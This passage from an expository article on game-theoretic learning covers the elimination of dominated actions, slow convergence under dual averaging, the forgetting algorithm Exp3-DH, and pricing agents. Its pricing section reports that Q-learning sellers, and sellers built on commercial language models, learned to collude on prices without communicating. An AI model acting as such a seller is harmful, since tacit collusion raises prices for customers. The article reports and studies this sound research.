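| 3 | −$c$, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

At first, only Row's action 1 is dominated. Once it is eliminated, Column's action 2 dominates Column's 1, then Row's 3 dominates Row's 2, and finally Column's 3 dominates Column's 2. In general, elimination takes $2K-2$ rounds and leaves only $(K, K)$, which is also the best outcome for both players. The name "diamond in the rough" refers to this outcome.

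In an approximate correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by departing from the recommendations. Such a distribution need not put nearly all its weight on $(K, K)$, because small errors grow along the chain of eliminations. Row always gains 1 by playing action 2 instead of action 1, so Row's action 1 can have a probability of only about $\varepsilon$. Column loses $c+1$ by switching from action 1 to action 2 when Row plays action 1, and gains 1 otherwise. Column will therefore accept a recommendation of action 1 even if Row plays action 1 only once in $c+2$ such cases, so Column's action 1 can be about $c$ times as likely as Row's action 1. Row's action 2 can then be about $c$ times as likely as Column's action 1, and so on. With $c = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ at one billionth, nine steps are enough to account for all the probability.

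Wu and colleagues prove that with $c = K = 10$, a distribution can satisfy every condition to within one billionth, yet give $(10, 10)$ zero probability and the players at most half of their payoffs there. The fastest swap-regret method known when they wrote needed about $10^{13}$ rounds to guarantee even this accuracy. Approximate Nash equilibria don't have this problem. Wang and colleagues prove that if the error is below $\Delta^2/(24N^2A)$, a player gives iteratively dominated actions a total probability of at most $2L\varepsilon/\Delta$. The players randomise independently, so Column's action carries no information about Row's, and a rare mistake by Row can't justify a common mistake by Column.

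### Why long memories cause delay

Exponential weights and fictitious play both belong to dual averaging, a family of algorithms that choose actions according to accumulated scores. In the diamond game, these scores hinder learning. Suppose that $K = 3$ and $c = 10$, and that both players use fictitious play and happen to play (1, 1) in each of the first ten rounds.

1. In those ten rounds, Column's 2 would have earned −10 instead of 1, so it is 110 points behind when Row moves to 2. It now gains one point per round, so Column needs 110 more rounds to switch.
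2. By then Column has played 1 for 120 rounds, and Row's 3 would have earned −10 instead of 2 in each of them. Row needs 1,440 rounds to make up the difference.
3. Row has now played 2 for 1,550 rounds, which puts Column's 3 behind Column's 2 by 18,600 points, and so by 18,600 rounds.

Each elimination step takes over ten times as long as the one before, because an action that will later be best keeps losing points until the other players stop playing the actions it does badly against.

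Wu and colleagues prove this for dual averaging when later rounds count no more than earlier ones. If $K$ is at least 3 and $c$ is at least $3K^2$, then with probability at least one quarter, one of the players puts zero probability on their solution action in every one of the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds. With 20 actions, this is about 387 million rounds. The delay occurs even if the players see what every action would have earned in each round, so it isn't due to a lack of information. Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos had already shown that under exponential weights, the probability of playing an action that is dominated before any elimination falls exponentially fast. The two results are consistent because one round of elimination is quick and only a long chain of them is slow.

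### Forgetting

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to let old payoffs fade. Their algorithm, Exp3-DH, modifies Exp3, a version of exponential weights for players who see only the payoff of the action they chose. Exp3 divides each observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action, so that rarely used actions get fair scores on average. Exp3-DH also shrinks all the old scores a little in every round, so that at time $t$ a payoff from round $\tau$ counts with weight

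$$\left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 20$, a payoff from halfway through the history has a weight of about one millionth. Because the weight depends on the ratio of the payoff's date to the current date, the effective memory grows with time, and the averages become more accurate as play continues. The algorithm also keeps trying every action, with a probability that slowly falls.

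The proof shows why this avoids the exponential delay. Apart from an additive term, each further round of elimination multiplies the time needed by about

$$\left(1 + \frac{8}{\Delta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest advantage of a dominating strategy. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and no forgetting, the factor is 81 for every round of elimination. If $\beta$ is about as large as the number of rounds, the factors for all the rounds together come to at most about 81. When all players use the algorithm, the total time is therefore polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and $1/\Delta$. A player who doesn't know how many rounds the game needs can set $\beta$ to the total number of actions.

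In simulations with noisy payoffs, Exp3-DH did much better than five other algorithms, including ones designed for fast learning in games. In a diamond game with 20 actions, the others completed only five or six of the 38 rounds of elimination in 100 million rounds of play.

Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a version of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. In their retelling of Akerlof's example, cars are equally likely to be worth \$1,000, \$500 or nothing to a buyer, and their owners value them at \$800, \$400 and nothing. A buyer won't pay more than the average of \$500, so the owners of the best cars withdraw. The average then falls to \$250, the owners of the middling cars withdraw too, and only worthless cars remain. With 50 sellers of different cars, elimination takes at least 99 rounds. Players using Exp3-DH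 got through these rounds quickly, and players using the other algorithms were much slower.

Because it forgets past payoffs, Exp3-DH has no regret guarantee, as Wang and colleagues note. It therefore need not find an equilibrium when elimination leaves several profiles, and a player who uses it has no assurance against opponents who learn differently. Wang and colleagues' own method avoids the delay by starting from a surviving profile, which the players find by iterative best response. The players then run exponential weights, with large early adjustments and enough repeated trials to keep the noise small. As long as the others stay almost entirely within the surviving set, every iteratively dominated action falls further behind in each round. The players therefore give these actions almost no probability, and the method finally drops them. This yields an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium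 that uses only surviving actions, up to the tolerance $\Delta$. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the method takes about $LNA/\Delta^2 + NA/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

### Populations that imitate or innovate

Evolutionary game theory studies the same question in large populations. In its standard model, the replicator dynamic, the share of members playing an action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. It is also the continuous-time counterpart of exponential weights. If $b$ strictly dominates $a$, their shares $x_a$ and $x_b$ satisfy

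$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_a}{x_b} = u_a - u_b < 0.$$

In a finite game the payoff gap stays above some positive number, so the ratio falls to zero at least exponentially fast. Once $a$ is almost never played, the same argument applies to actions that are dominated when $a$ is removed. Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull proved in 1996 that a class of dynamics, including this one, eliminates every iteratively dominated action.

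Other plausible dynamics don't always eliminate even strictly dominated actions. In the replicator dynamic, people imitate each other, so an action can spread only from people who already use it. Hofbauer and William Sandholm considered dynamics in which people also try rare or unused actions, and showed in 2011 that strictly dominated actions can then survive indefinitely in some games. One of their examples takes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the population keeps cycling and adds a copy of scissors whose payoff is always slightly lower. When scissors does well, the copy also does better than what most people are playing, so people switch to both. They move from the copy to scissors only slowly, because the difference is small, and the next cycle brings new users before the old ones have left. If the population settled down, the copy would die out.

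### Sellers that learn to set prices

Two sellers can both profit from playing a dominated action. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning, a standard method for learning to act in a changing environment. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, yet they usually captured about 70 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. In later experiments, Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in sellers based on commercial language models.

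In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah ask which learning algorithms can't do this. In their market, a seller with a lower price gets more customers but not all of them. In the simplest case there are no costs, every customer buys from someone, and seller 1 earns

$$\frac{p_1}{1 + e^{\,p_1 - p_2}}.$$

The competitive equilibrium price is 2, and each seller then earns 1. If both sellers could agree on a price, they would raise it without limit.

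The no-regret condition isn't enough to prevent collusion here. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the eleventh. Each averages about 2.73 per round, and a seller who charged the same price in every round against the other's pattern would average at most about 2.34. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Nisan and Zerah show that such patterns exist with prices above any chosen level. Requiring no swap regret would rule this pattern out, since a seller gains by charging about 27 in the rounds when both would charge 30.

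Nisan and Zerah define a class of algorithms that prevent it. An action is $\delta$-empirically dominated if one other action would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a $\delta$ such that the agent uses such actions in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds in the long run. The requirement is mild because it concerns only actions that have almost always been worse than one fixed alternative.

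They prove that when all players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they use any action removable by iterated dominance tends to zero, provided each removed action is dominated by another action rather than only by a mixture. The argument follows the order of elimination. Once the other players rarely use the actions eliminated earlier, the next dominated action earns less than its dominator in almost every round, so a domination-avoiding player must come to use it rarely too. The theorem doesn't cover actions that only a mixture dominates. In the T, M and B game with $x = 2$, for example, it doesn't rule out any action.

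In the pricing game, undercutting drives the elimination. Suppose both sellers can choose whole-number prices from 1 to 10. Then 9 strictly dominates 10, because a price of 9 earns about 6.6 and a price of 10 earns 5 when the rival charges 10, and 9 also earns more against every lower rival price. Once 10 is eliminated, 8 dominates 9, and the process continues until 4 is eliminated. The price 1 is also eliminated, because 2 dominates it, so only 2 and 3 survive. In general, every surviving price lies within two grid steps of the competitive price.

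Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including fictitious play, exponential weights whose adjustments shrink over time, and every algorithm with no swap regret. An agent is also domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each of finitely many situations, such as each combination of last round's prices. So memory of past prices alone can't explain how Q-learning agents collude.

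Q-learning agents differ because they maximise the immediate payoff plus the expected future payoffs from the new situation. Such an agent can learn that undercutting raises its profit now but leads to a price war later, and therefore keep its price high, even though a lower price would always have earned more in the same round. Nisan and Zerah compare this with the marshmallow test, in which a child gets a second sweet for not eating the first. A domination-avoiding agent would fail the test, since it gives up any action that is nearly always worse in the short run. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of the class of domination-avoiding agents, because sufficiently clever agents will not belong to it.

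The theorem also doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Exponential weights is both domination-avoiding and a form of dual averaging, so it eventually reaches the solution in the diamond game, but it may need exponentially many rounds. This wasn't a practical problem in the pricing market. In Nisan and Zerah's simulations with Calvano's parameters and 15 possible prices, exponential weights and a related algorithm settled at the competitive price within a million rounds.

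### Fast learning that never leaves dominated actions

A theorem published in July 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some games, no-regret algorithms can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at the fastest possible rate while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round. These include simple games like the two roads with the pointless toll, and the result still holds if the costs change slightly.

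Their algorithms follow a schedule. In odd rounds the first driver takes the first road and the second driver takes the second, in even rounds they swap, and both always pay the toll. Each driver's program contains its own part of the schedule and a list of the costs it should observe. It follows the schedule until an observed cost differs from the list, then switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The guarantee therefore holds against any opponent, because regret stays small before the first mismatch and the ordinary algorithm limits it afterwards. When both drivers use these programs, the observations always match. Each driver pays 1.2 per round, less than the 1.5 that any fixed choice of road would cost, so neither has any regret.

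The two results are compatible because they assume different things about the players. In every round of the schedule, the same road without the toll would have been cheaper by 0.2. A domination-avoiding agent would stop paying the toll, but the scheduled programs keep paying it, and their swap regret grows by 0.2 per round. Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers every algorithm that gives up an action when another has consistently done better, while Piliouras and colleagues need only one set of no-regret algorithms that keep playing such an action.

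Piliouras and colleagues describe their algorithms as "adversarially selected", and somebody who knows the game has to write the schedule and the list of expected costs in advance, so the theorem gives no reason to expect exponential weights to keep paying the toll. It does show that a proof of no regret, even at the fastest rate, isn't evidence that an algorithm avoids dominated actions. Checking only for regret would not expose the scheduled programs, but comparing each road with and without the toll would expose them within a few rounds.
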